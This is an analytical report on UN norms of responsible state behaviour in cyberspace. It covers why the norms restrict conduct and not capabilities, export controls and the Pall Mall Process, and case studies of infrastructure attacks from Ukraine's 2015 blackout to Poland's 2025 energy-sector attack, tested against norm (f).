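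The omission matters to countries at war. If norm (f) held only in peacetime, Ukraine could not invoke it against Russia, as it did in July 2026 over cyberattacks on energy and telecommunications that it said were meant to amplify missile and drone strikes. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that several governments had already cited wartime cyber operations as breaches of the norms. Pakistan asked in July for a commitment to keep hospitals, energy and water off limits "during peace and conflict". That would go beyond norm (f), because it would rule out attacks that the law of armed conflict permits.

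### How the eleven norms divide

The table sorts the norms by what they require of a state and gives some of what the 2021 experts added.

| Kind of rule | Norms | Added in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint in a state's own operations | (f), (k) | Review operations that may affect another state's infrastructure; consider a public promise not to use emergency response teams for attacks |
| Control of territory | (c) | Act on a notice given in good faith; acknowledging a notice does not mean agreeing with it |
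| Respect for human rights | (e) | Arbitrary or unlawful mass surveillance can harm the right to privacy |
| Protection, cooperation and care in judging incidents | (a), (b), (d), (g), (h), (j) | Consult the state where an attack seems to have started; use common templates to ask for help; consider curbing the sale of vulnerabilities |
| Control of tools | (i) | Certify products; consider prohibiting hidden functions and the exploitation of vulnerabilities |

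The division is rough. Norm (e) also restrains a state's own conduct, for instance, but mainly towards people and not towards another state's systems.

The 2021 guidance brings norm (i) closer to a limit on capability. The norm covers only the "proliferation" of malicious tools, but the experts referred to preventing their "development and proliferation", which would cover making a tool as well as passing it on. They also suggested that governments consider measures to prohibit the exploitation of vulnerabilities that may compromise systems and networks. Taken literally, such a measure would bar a country's own intelligence service from much of its work.

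Governments show little sign of taking it literally. The experts said only that states "can consider" these measures, and most of the others on their list concern the safety of commercial products, such as requiring suppliers to design for security. The word "malicious" also makes it easy for governments to exempt their own tools, because every government can describe its tools as lawful and necessary.

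### Why Russia wanted a limit and the United States did not

The measurement explanation implies that states considered limits on capability and gave them up because they could not make them work. According to Lewis, Russia's original aim was to constrain American military development of a technology in which Russia was far behind. Russia therefore had an obvious interest in a limit, and the United States in avoiding one. Those interests would have been the same even if cyber weapons had been as easy to count as tanks.

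Russia's allies and partners took up the idea in weaker forms. In 2011 Russia, China and two Central Asian states sent the UN a draft code of conduct committing countries not to proliferate "information weapons". The revised code of 2015, which the experts noted in their report of that year, no longer mentioned such weapons. Even the main supporters of a limit had moved towards rules on use by the time the experts wrote the eleven norms. They may have come to think that a limit was impractical, or seen that they would not get one.

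American officials have often objected that nobody could verify a cyber treaty, and the technical case for this is strong. But the United States has also given other reasons. In 2004 it told the UN that a convention on military uses was unnecessary because the law of armed conflict already governed them. In the second working group, Kastelic records, the United States and several allies opposed a treaty because they thought the real problem was states' failure to comply with existing norms. Lewis adds that Washington and its allies distrust the idea of a binding accord partly because it is Russian, and that Russia wants to use an agreement to constrain speech. Some of Russia's proposals support the last point. In 2021, for example, Russia suggested a norm against information campaigns that undermine other states' political stability, which could cover a good deal of ordinary journalism.

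Lewis also gives the best direct evidence for the measurement explanation. The early expert groups borrowed from European arms control, including the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, which capped each side's tanks, artillery and aircraft. But he writes that the second working group's report contains no numerical ceilings or thresholds because it is hard to see how to apply them to something as intangible as cyberspace. He is discussing confidence-building measures, the warnings and exchanges of information that states use to try to reassure one another, rather than the norms, but writing a ceiling into a norm would raise the same difficulty.

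The report also omits advance notice of operations, for reasons unrelated to measurement. A government could easily tell another that it was about to break into its networks, but it won't, because cyber operations depend on secrecy and surprise.

In the same commentary, Lewis says no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations, and UN negotiations routinely leave out espionage. He recalls that some Western powers were not unhappy when the talks deadlocked over the law of war, because the deadlock left them free to act. He also thinks governments lack a reason to negotiate seriously. The Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into decades of arms control, and no cyberattack has had a comparable effect.

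So there are at least two explanations, that states could not measure cyber capability and that the strongest states did not want to limit it. Both can be true, but they imply different outcomes when someone proposes a limit that requires no measurement.

### Proposals to limit the tools

Two such proposals came before the second working group, but states adopted neither. In 2022 Russia suggested that states reaffirm a commitment to abandon the "creation of new ICTs specifically designed to harm" other countries' infrastructure and information resources. (ICTs, or information and communications technologies, is the UN's term for computers and networks.) China called on all countries to commit themselves to "non-proliferation of offensive cyber technology". Russia's text would have barred states from making new weapons, while China's would have barred them from spreading the technology, a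 restriction that would probably suit countries that already have it.

Both proposals were for voluntary norms, like norm (f). They contained no numbers, so they needed no unit of measurement, and they provided for no inspectors. If the difficulty of counting had been the only obstacle, states could presumably have accepted them, at least as statements of good intent.

Their failure is not conclusive, however. Kastelic lists about three dozen proposals for new norms from the four years of talks, and none won consensus, including several on data and internet governance that had nothing to do with weapons. Because the talks worked by consensus, one determined objector could block a proposal. The Russian text also depended on the designer's intent, which creates a problem of definition.

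A pledge not to build weapons is also riskier to keep than a pledge not to use them. As Dahinden's case for a ban on first use implies, a state that has kept its weapons can retaliate in kind if another state breaks its promise. A state that gave them up would lose that option, and it might not discover the deception until it was attacked. Difficulty in verifying compliance is therefore a stronger objection to limits on capability than to rules of conduct, even if both are voluntary. But this is because states want to be able to retaliate in kind. A government that neither wanted cyber weapons nor feared those of other states could sign Russia's text without being concerned about verification.

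Delegations spoke on norms more than 800 times in the group's eleven sessions, and Kastelic sorts what they said under seven themes, such as protecting infrastructure, securing supply chains and respecting human rights. The seven do not include whether cyber weapons can be counted. Delegates did argue about how to prove who had carried out an attack. Some rejected accusations by individual governments as politicised, and Cuba, China and Pakistan wanted an impartial international body to decide who was responsible. The group's final report does not mention this discussion.

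Attribution is a problem for rules of conduct. States agreed to norm (f) without solving it, so they evidently don't insist on verification before accepting a voluntary rule. The lack of verification is a better reason for keeping cyber rules non-binding than for limiting them to conduct.

This suggests that the difficulty of measurement explains why the UN texts contain no numerical ceilings. The major powers' wish to keep offensive tools seems a better explanation for why states have not made even a voluntary pledge against building or spreading them. Nobody can be very confident about the motives, though, because the expert groups met in private and governments give the reasons they are prepared to defend when they meet in public. Lewis was close to the talks, but he is one American participant writing years later, and his summary leaves things out. For example, he says states proposed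 two new norms in the second working group, whereas Kastelic found about three dozen proposals.

### Export controls and the Pall Mall Process

Outside the UN, some governments have made rules about the tools themselves. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which include the United States and Russia but not China, coordinate their export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 they extended these controls to systems for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software". They defined this, roughly, as software made to evade monitoring or defeat a computer's defences, and then to extract or alter data or make a program run instructions from outside. A company may need a licence from its government to sell such a system abroad.

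Much of this definition concerns what the software does to a computer. An official can apply it without deciding whether the buyer means to spy, attack or test a network, though the official may ask about that before granting a licence. States can therefore write a workable definition of at least some cyber tools without relying on the buyer's intent. But the definition covered too much. Security researchers complained that they might need a licence to tell a foreign supplier about a flaw in its product, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

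Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement among suppliers, governments apply their strictest controls to missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. An engineer can calculate both figures from the design. No such numbers separate a dangerous exploit from a harmless one, so the Wassenaar members had to describe a function instead. Lewis holds up the missile regime as a model for cyber norms because its members share intelligence, agree about the danger and, he says, have seldom broken its rules, even though it has no inspectors. The states that a similar regime for cyber tools would need do not agree about the danger, or even about who poses it.

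The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in February 2024, deals with the commercial market in hacking tools and services. In 2025, its participants followed their first declaration with a voluntary code of practice for states. The code covers how governments should regulate the companies that sell these tools and how they should buy and use the tools themselves. Britain, France, Canada and Switzerland were among those that tried to bring this work into the UN by proposing new guidance under norm (i) that would encourage states to restrain the trade.

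Neither scheme limits the cyber tools a government may hold. A Wassenaar member can build any number of intrusion tools at home, and a participant in the Pall Mall Process can keep buying them if it does so responsibly. Governments have been more willing to control other people's access to cyber tools than their own. The difficulty of measurement does not easily explain this, because a definition good enough for an export licence could also be used, if imperfectly, for a domestic ban.

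### Lewis's norm against prepositioning

Lewis thinks the UN should now take up the subjects it has avoided, and he suggests a norm under which states would "refrain in peacetime from placing malware on other nation's infrastructure" for later disruption. Unlike norm (f), this would give a government grounds to complain as soon as a power company in its country found such malware. It would still be a rule of conduct, because states could continue to develop and possess the malware.

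The reference to later disruption again requires proof of intent, which is difficult because the intruder could say that it was only spying. The word "malware" creates another loophole, because an intruder with a stolen administrator's password can often switch equipment off using the software already installed, and so may not need to leave any malicious code behind. A norm against gaining access at all would avoid both problems, but it would also prohibit espionage, and the major powers would almost certainly reject it.

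Other states have proposed broader wording. In 2021 China suggested that states oppose activities that "impair or steal important data" of other states' critical infrastructure, and it called for something similar in July 2026. Wiring diagrams copied from an electricity company would presumably count as important data. Bangladesh proposed that states refrain from unauthorised access to data stored in another state's jurisdiction, which would rule out most remote spying, whether on infrastructure or anything else. Neither proposal became a norm. A government can propose such a rule without stopping its own spies, so the proposals are weak evidence of what their sponsors would accept in practice.

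Lewis concedes that "peacetime" in his proposed norm is open to interpretation, that attackers would find the restriction inconvenient, and that no country will renounce surprise attack. He expects states to break any new norm often, as they do the existing ones, and he sees no room at present for a new UN agreement. He still thinks a promise not to preposition would make relations more stable, and that governments could start discussing one now.

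He would pair it with exchanges of information about offensive capabilities. Since states won't reveal their exploits, he suggests they share proxies, such as the size of their cyber forces, their military doctrines and, in general terms, their cyber budgets. These are too crude for a cap, but they could still be informative. If a neighbour trebled its cyber force in two years, a government would want to know why, even if it could not say how much more dangerous the neighbour had become. Lewis estimates that as many as fifty countries may have offensive cyber capabilities, and some now discuss theirs openly, so the exchange could build on what they already disclose.

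### The dispute over binding rules in 2026

Russia and several other countries pressed for binding rules at the Global Mechanism's first plenary in July 2026, while most Western states, led by the United States, insisted on voluntary ones, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* ("The Global Mechanism in Action").

Cuba made the fullest case for a treaty in the debate on norms. It argued that voluntary norms depend on each state's political will, that the yearly rise in cyberattacks shows such norms are not enough, and that not all countries took part in writing them. It wanted binding obligations with permanent monitoring, and suggested the indicators in an existing UN index of national cybersecurity as a possible starting point. That index deals with how well countries protect themselves, so it would reveal little about their offensive capabilities.

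Israel replied that a treaty would be premature because states do not agree on the key concepts, and that they should first comply better with the norms they already have. Ukraine observed that the UN Charter is binding and that this has not stopped Russia from violating it. Ukraine's example suggests that legal force alone would not secure compliance, but a treaty would still be useful because it would give victims a claim to redress.

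Many small states opposed new rules for a more practical reason. Tonga, where ransomware had encrypted the national health information system the year before, said that drafting new language took time away from helping states apply the existing rules. Kiribati pointed out that it has few officials to send to long negotiations. These countries wanted help with implementation, for example through a voluntary checklist that the second working group had drafted.

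Support for new rules did not always mean support for a treaty. Iran asked for additional voluntary norms and wanted the chair to compile states' existing proposals. China also wanted new norms, including some on artificial intelligence. Brazil thought the meeting could both carry out the old norms and develop new ones. It said the 2015 norms had lasted because they address actions rather than particular technologies. This reason for preferring rules of conduct does not depend on arguments about measurement. Lewis is less impressed by the norms' durability and thinks they need updating for cloud computing and artificial intelligence.

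The transcript contains about 35 statements on norms, and no government in them gave the impossibility of counting cyber weapons as a reason to oppose limits on them. Israel's remark about key concepts came closest. In the earlier debate on threats, Pakistan said that the military use of commercial hardware and software made non-proliferation exceptionally difficult, but it asked for guardrails on offensive capabilities. The United States did not speak in the debate on norms, and Russia spoke only to answer Ukraine, so two of the most important views are missing.

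Elsewhere in the session, Russia and China complained about other countries' capabilities. According to Kommersant, the Russian delegate said that several states were openly moving from defence to offence, and he objected to hidden functions that suppliers build into their products for intelligence services. China accused an unnamed country, plainly the United States, of seeking absolute superiority and aggressively building up its offensive potential. The American delegate said the threats came from particular countries and named Iran. NAIIS (2026), a Russian association that takes part in the talks as an outside body, hopes binding obligations would help prevent the spread of malicious software and hardware. Some supporters of a treaty thus still want it to restrict tools as well as conduct, as Russia did in 1998.

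In the autumn, the argument moved to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, a report by the Senegalese news site PressAfrik, says that Russia submitted a draft resolution favouring a legally binding treaty centred on national sovereignty. France said that Russia's conduct was incompatible with the principles it preached there, and Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control the Global Mechanism from outside because it could not do so from within. Russia called its text neutral and faithful to earlier UN work. No vote result had been reported by 7 October 2026.

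The choice of forum matters because the Assembly can decide by majority, whereas a single state can block a decision in the Global Mechanism. The UN convention on cybercrime began as a Russian proposal. Most Western countries opposed it, but in December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on it. A majority could open negotiations on a cyber security treaty in the same way, but it could not make the states with the most advanced cyber forces join.

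## Attacks on infrastructure tested against the norms

Both sides of that dispute cite how states have behaved under the existing norms, which assumes we can tell when a state has broken one. It is often hard to tell whether a state has broken norm (f), on critical infrastructure, even after investigators have established what happened to the machines.

### Six questions for each attack

An operation clearly breaches norm (f) only if a state was responsible for it, it damaged infrastructure or impaired its service, the state intended that effect, and the operation was contrary to international law. Unintended impairment may also be a breach. For each attack, this section also considers who holds the state responsible, whether anyone invoked the norm, and what followed. It also considers whether there was an armed conflict, because the law of armed conflict permits some attacks that would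 be unlawful in peacetime.

The seven cases in the table are a biased sample. Each became public because somebody detected and disclosed it, and most did visible harm. If the norm led a government to drop a plan to black out a neighbour, there would be no incident to study. The cases can therefore show how the norm applies and how governments respond to a breach, but not how often it has deterred an attack. Western governments also publish more accusations than most, which probably makes Russia's share of the known cases larger than its share of all operations.

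| Case | State blamed, and by whom | Damage or impairment | Intended | Contrary to international law | Armed conflict | Norm invoked, and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | Russia, by Ukraine and later the US | Yes, about 225,000 customers lost power for hours | Yes | Probably | Yes, though Russia denied being a party | Not in the US alert; sanctions and charges from 2020 |
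| Colonial Pipeline, US, 2021 | None; the US blamed criminals in Russia | Yes, a five-day shutdown | The criminals wanted money | No clear breach by a state | No | US pressed Russia to act; arrests in 2022 |
| Viasat satellite network, 2022 | Russia, by the EU, UK and US | Yes, in Ukraine and beyond | Yes in Ukraine, unclear elsewhere | Disputable | Yes, in Ukraine | EU cited UN expectations |
| Volt Typhoon, US, disclosed 2023 | China, by the US | None known | For later use, says the US | Unclear | No | Warnings and removal of malware |
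| Iranian fuel and steel, 2021–2023 | Israel, by Iranian officials | Yes | Yes | Probably, if a state did it | Not openly | No joint Western response |
| Poland's energy sector, 2025 | Russia, by Poland, the EU and UK | Yes, but little loss of service | Yes | Yes, says Poland | No | EU and Poland cited norms; joint sanctions |
| Caracas power cut, 2026 | US; its president hinted at it | Yes, but the cause is uncertain | Apparently | Disputed | Yes, though the US called it law enforcement | No coordinated sanctions |

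### A blackout on the day of the resolution

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off the electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on the new norms the same day, without a vote. One company began to lose substations at about 3.35 p.m., according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), written by specialists in industrial security with the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. That was 8.35 a.m. in New York, so the power probably went out before the Assembly endorsed the norms. But the experts who wrote them, including Russia's, had agreed on the text that summer.

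*Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, draws on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The investigators could not examine the technical evidence themselves. They learned that the attackers had struck the three companies within half an hour of one another. Several people had opened the circuit breakers using remote-control software and probably stolen passwords. The attackers then wiped computers and corrupted the built-in software of devices at the substations, apparently to slow repairs. SANS and E-ISAC add that the attackers flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages.

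The outage lasted three hours at the first company's substations and several hours overall. The attackers disconnected the substations by operating the control system much as an employee would. SANS and E-ISAC found that neither of the two malicious programs involved could have done this, contrary to some accounts. Investigators also saw no exploit code. Staff had opened infected Office documents and agreed to run the macros inside them. A cap on exploits, even if there had been a way to count them, would therefore not have applied to this attack. A broader ban on malicious code would have covered some of the tools used, while norm (f) covers the whole attack.

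The harm was modest on a national scale, and SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low. But the norm sets no minimum level of harm, and the companies were still operating with restrictions two months later. NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE) lists the motive as unknown in *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, but thinks the attackers most likely wanted to test such an operation. The motive matters little, because a state that blacks out a region as a test has still done so intentionally.

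Whether the attack was lawful is harder to judge. Russia had annexed Crimea the year before and fighting continued in eastern Ukraine, so there was an armed conflict, although Russia denied being a party to the fighting in the east. In war, a power company is a lawful target only if its supply contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. These companies served areas far from the front, and a test would hardly count as such an advantage. The attack was therefore probably unlawful whether or not Russia was a party to the fighting.

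Ukrainian officials blamed Russia's security services almost at once, but other governments took years. In its alert of February 2016, the US government advised power companies on their defences but did not name a state. CISA updated the alert in July 2021 to attribute the attack to Russian state hackers. By then the EU had imposed sanctions on a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and American prosecutors had charged six GRU officers over this and other attacks. Russia flatly denied that it conducts such operations, as it usually does.

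### Criminals, spillover and dormant access

In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution and restarted it five days later. President Biden said that American intelligence had no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that the criminals were in Russia and so Russia had some responsibility to deal with them. The Kremlin denied any part in the attack, and DarkSide said it only wanted money.

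Biden's complaint was closer to norm (c), on the use of a state's territory, than to norm (f), because he was not accusing Russia of supporting the gang. A government may know that ransomware gangs live in its cities without knowing about a particular attack, but that excuse is weaker once a victim state gives it specific information. American officials said they later gave Russia information about ransomware criminals. In January 2022 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, arrested members of a different gang, REvil, and an American official said one of them was responsible for the Colonial attack.

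Of the seven cases, this one comes closest to the norm working as intended. But the arrests came eight months after the attack, while the United States and Russia were negotiating over Ukraine, and Russia may have wanted something in return. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the cooperation ended.

Applying norm (c) also depends on being able to tell a gang from a government. Mraz (2026), in *Securing Cyberspace for Peace*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, notes reports that state-linked groups used criminals' tools in 2025 and sometimes used the criminals themselves. A state accused under norm (f) of directing a gang can still say that it only failed to police its territory, a lesser charge that it can answer by promising to do more.

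The attack on the satellite company Viasat raises the problem of spillover. Just before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers disabled modems on one of the company's networks. Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, a manufacturer lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating electricity.

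The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia that May, and Russia denied responsibility. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the attack was meant to disrupt Ukrainian command and control during the invasion. An army's communications are a military objective, so his account comes close to describing a lawful target. If Russia ever admitted the attack, it could therefore argue that the effects inside Ukraine fell outside norm (f). Its opponents could reply that the invasion was illegal and so was an operation launched to support it.

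The German turbines were in a country that was not at war. But Russia may not have meant to affect them, so a breach there depends on whether the word "intentionally" in the norm applies to impairing infrastructure as well as damaging it. The EU said the attack was contrary to what all UN members, including Russia, expect of responsible states. By then the EU had imposed heavy sanctions over the invasion, so it is almost impossible to isolate any penalty for breaking a cyber norm.

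There was no harm to assess in Volt Typhoon, the American name for a hacking campaign against infrastructure in the United States. In February 2024 American agencies reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications organisations, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies judged that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis. China denied responsibility. A Chinese state cybersecurity centre blamed a criminal gang and accused the United States of spreading disinformation.

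*Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, describes the campaign as more aggressive than political espionage but short of armed conflict. The campaign falls outside norm (f) because nothing broke. It may not even meet some definitions of prepositioning. Mraz defines prepositioning as covertly placing malware in systems, whereas the Volt Typhoon intruders relied heavily on stolen passwords and software already installed. The Americans responded mainly by telling network owners what to look for. The FBI, with a court's permission, also removed malware from hundreds of home and office routers that the hackers had used to hide their traffic.

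### Operations linked to the United States and Israel

Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges in Iran before the UN norms existed, so only later attacks on Iran can be tested against the norms. In October 2021 an attack disabled the payment system at petrol stations across the country. Another in December 2023 hit about 70 per cent of stations, according to the oil minister. In June 2022 an attack struck three steel companies and forced at least one to halt production. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility and said it was retaliating against the Iranian government.

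Iranian officials blamed Israel, sometimes together with the United States, but Israel has not acknowledged the attacks. If a state's involvement were established, the attacks on petrol stations would be a fairly strong case under norm (f), because millions of people rely on the stations and the attackers plainly meant to stop them working. Predatory Sparrow said that in 2023 it had warned the emergency services in advance and deliberately left some stations running. If true, that was a form of restraint, though norm (f) makes no exception for attackers who give warning.

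Western governments did not join Iran's accusation, although the attacks resembled operations for which they had condemned Russia. They may have lacked evidence or been unwilling to help Iran against Israel. Either way, whether anyone invokes the norm seems to depend partly on who the victim is.

In January 2026 American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. President Trump said afterwards that "a certain expertise that we have" had turned off most of the city's lights. The remark suggests a cyber operation but doesn't establish one, because bombs can also cut off power. If it was a cyber operation, the United States would have difficulty defending it. The blackout might have been lawful in war, but Washington told the UN Security Council that it was not at war with Venezuela and had carried out a law-enforcement operation. The law of armed conflict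 applies to the fighting whatever the parties call it, but a government that denies being at war cannot easily rely on what that law permits. Many states thought the raid violated the UN Charter. If it did, a blackout that supported it probably violated international law too.

Reports of cyber operations in the 2026 conflict with Iran raise the same question of whether the targets were military. The reports are hard to check because both sides have reasons to exaggerate or deny what they did, and few victims publish an investigation in wartime.

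### Poland, December 2025

Poland did publish one, and it was not at war with Russia, so its case is the clearest test of norm (f). On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national response team, likens the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

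Each farm feeds the grid through an unstaffed substation that the grid operator supervises remotely. The intruders came in through firewalls that were open to the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication. Many devices inside still used the manufacturer's default password. The intruders loaded corrupted software onto the controllers, which then restarted endlessly, and on other devices they deleted files or changed the passwords and network addresses. The operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska calculated that losing all 30 would not have destabilised the national grid.

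At the large heat plant, the attackers tried to spread a wiper, a program that destroys data, but security software blocked it. They had stolen information from the plant long before. Investigators found suspicious activity there from March 2025, including an interest in machines with "scada" (industrial control systems) in their names. They could not fully confirm that the same intruders were behind the activity in the spring and the attack in December. If they were, the plant spent nine months in much the same position as Volt Typhoon's victims, with an intruder in its network but no damage done. The attackers in Ukraine may also have had access for six months or more. During those months, neither country had grounds to complain under norm (f).

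In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) described another attack, on a smaller heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment equipment, which stopped the joint production of heat and electricity. For the previous seven months, the attack on Poland had appeared to interrupt only communications. The plant's operators reacted quickly, the outage was short, and residents kept their heating. The attackers got in through a private mobile-phone network that the plant's equipment used to communicate. CERT Polska believes that nobody had seen this route in a real attack before.

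The attack therefore impaired the operation of a power plant but hardly affected its service to the public. Norm (f) refers to both, so a lawyer for Russia could argue that a town that kept its heating had suffered no impairment. The word "damages" is a better basis for the complaint, because the attackers destroyed controllers at the wind and solar farms. But the farms must also count as critical infrastructure. To show how much this can matter, Interface cites Germany, whose law designates only some hospitals as critical. On a literal reading, an attacker could disable a small German hospital without breaching the norm.

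Governments described the harm less carefully than the investigators did. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says the attack failed but could have left 500,000 people without electricity. That figure probably comes from the large heat plant, but CERT Polska was counting heat customers, not electricity customers. A senior Polish minister had said the country came "very close" to a blackout, which is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's finding about the farms.

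#### Who did it

Poland's prime minister said early on that "groups directly linked to the Russian services" had prepared the attacks, according to the Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure*. The security company ESET named Sandworm, a GRU group, according to E&E News' *Russian government hackers blamed for major recent cyberattack on Polish energy grid*. CERT Polska disagreed, because the wiper shared some features with Sandworm's earlier tools but too few to identify its author. The attackers' servers and hacked routers also overlapped heavily with those of another group, usually linked to the FSB. CERT Polska still could not rule out that Sandworm had played some part.

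A second wiper, which the attackers used against the manufacturing company, did not help identify them. CERT Polska thinks a large language model probably wrote most of it, and found nothing distinctive in the code. It contained comments that made no sense and a method of overwriting files that was apparently meant to be faster but was actually slower. Programmers' habits have often helped investigators connect one piece of malware to another. If attackers increasingly have models write their code, these habits will be less useful as clues, and investigators will have to rely more on the servers and accounts that the attackers used.

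Norm (f) applies whether the GRU or the FSB was responsible, because both are organs of the Russian state. The difference matters more for whether the public believes the accusation, because a government that rejects it can point out that the accusers' own experts first named a different agency.

On 13 July 2026, Britain and the EU blamed the attack on Poland's grid on Centre 16, the FSB's signals intelligence unit. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* describes their response as the first package of cyber sanctions they had coordinated. France said it would summon the Russian ambassador, according to Euronews' *Paris to summon Russia envoy over vast cyber campaign* (2026).

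The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called such accusations baseless and said that "we never hear any evidence" (AFP, *Russia slams 'baseless' EU accusations of cyber attacks*, 2026). Russia's ambassador in Berlin said that the EU had offered no proof (Teslova, *Russia rejects EU cyberattack allegations as 'groundless'*, 2026). They are wrong about the attack itself, because CERT Polska has published server addresses, malware samples and a reconstruction of the intruders' steps. Their objection is stronger against the attribution of the servers to a named unit of the FSB. French investigators published a technical report on Centre 16 the same day, but outsiders still have to take part of that attribution on trust.

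#### Which law did it break?

In the Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026), the foreign ministry said that the sanctions responded to actions "violating international law as well as established norms". It did not say which rule of international law Russia had broken. A few dozen ruined controllers and a stopped turbine would be a weak case for a breach of the ban on the use of force. The rule against intervention requires coercion, and no one has reported that the attackers demanded anything of Poland. That leaves sovereignty, and the attack was unlawful under the French view of sovereignty but not under the British one.

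The UK government called the attack reckless and irresponsible but did not call it illegal, and the omission may have been intentional. If Britain applied its own legal position strictly, it might have to conclude that Russia did not breach norm (f) by deliberately destroying equipment in an ally's power system in the middle of winter.

### How cases escape norm (f)

The requirement that an operation violate international law leaves more of these cases in doubt than any other part of the norm. Viasat and Caracas are in doubt because they took place during war, and Poland because governments disagree about sovereignty. Volt Typhoon falls outside the norm because it did no damage, Colonial Pipeline because no state carried it out, and the Iranian attacks because nobody has proved that a state carried them out.

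Accused governments, however, hardly ever use the legal argument. Russia and China deny responsibility, and Israel says nothing. None of them has admitted attacking another country's civilian services and claimed a right to do so. Trump's remark about Caracas comes closest to an open admission. Denial is easier than a legal defence because it commits a government to nothing and avoids revealing what its hackers can do. But it also suggests that governments expect to lose something by admitting such an attack, which would be odd if they thought the norm and the law behind it didn't matter.

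The think tank Interface would judge operations mainly by their effects. It proposes seven "red flags", among them injury to people, physical disruption or destruction, and prepositioning, which means gaining access to civilian infrastructure in order to disrupt it later. The 2015 attack in Ukraine would raise the flag for physical disruption, and Volt Typhoon would raise the one for prepositioning if the American account of its purpose is right. States could apply the flags without first settling the dispute over sovereignty, though intent would still matter for prepositioning. No group of states has adopted the proposal. Interface also thinks that cyber operators rarely try to comply fully with norms but do weigh the political consequences and the risk of retaliation. If so, how other governments respond to an attack matters more than how the rule is worded.

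### Whether the norm changed the response

The first Western sanctions over the Ukrainian blackout came more than four years after the attack, and those over the attack in Poland came after six and a half months. The norm already existed in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Possible reasons are that Poland belongs to the EU and NATO, that the EU had no sanctions regime for cyberattacks until 2019, and that by 2026 European governments had few relations with Moscow left to protect.

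The two halves of the July package offer a better comparison. The EU's *Cyber / Russia* statement told Russia to respect the UN norms and international law, and announced sanctions on nine people and four entities. The UK sanctioned 24 people and organisations without mentioning the norms in its announcement, so governments evidently do not need norm (f) to justify a penalty. The sanctions did not closely match the Polish attack either. The EU and the UK both blamed the FSB for it, but the intelligence officers they said they were sanctioning belonged to the GRU, and the British list also included propagandists and the sellers of password-stealing software.

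The norms were more useful a week later in New York, where the EU (2026) told the first session of the Global Mechanism that encouraging criminals and companies to act as proxies was contrary to the norms on territory and on critical infrastructure. It presented its sanctions as a response. Ukraine, Moldova, Norway and several other countries outside the EU aligned themselves with the statement. The EU summarised norm (f) as a rule not to "target" others' infrastructure. That is broader than the norm's wording, because it would cover a failed attack, such as the one on Poland's large heat plant.

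Estonia, backed by the whole EU, also objected to a Russian security company, Positive Technologies, joining the forum as an outside stakeholder. The EU said the company had supported Russian operations, which contradicted the forum's purpose. Exclusion from a UN meeting is a small penalty, but this one was directly connected to the norms.

Sanctions are in principle a larger penalty, but Peskov told reporters that Russia had adapted to the "tens of thousands" already imposed on it and had learned to circumvent them. He would say so whether or not it was true. Still, a government that has already used most of its economic penalties over the war in Ukraine has fewer left to threaten when someone attacks a power plant, and the 13 names the EU added in July can't have changed Russia's calculations much.

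## Incident counts and the 2015 US–China pledge

Sanctions come after an attack, so they provide little evidence about attacks that a rule may have prevented. Measuring whether a rule has made attacks rarer requires counts from before and after states adopted it, and some idea of what would have happened without it. Nobody has all of this for the UN norms. The nearest substitute is evidence about a pledge between the United States and China. On 25 September 2015, three months before the General Assembly endorsed the norms, the two countries promised not to steal trade secrets for the benefit of their companies. FireEye, a security company, had records of Chinese intrusions going back more than two years before the pledge.

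### A promise about purpose

President Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage, according to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). UN norm (f) uses the same phrase. Like the norm, the pledge restricted conduct and left both countries free to keep their hackers and tools.

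The pledge's main limit is that its written version covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", as Conventus Law (2015) quotes it. When a Chinese unit steals the design of a navigation system, China breaks the pledge if the files are for a state-owned manufacturer but not if they are for the air force, and an investigator at the victim company would see no difference.

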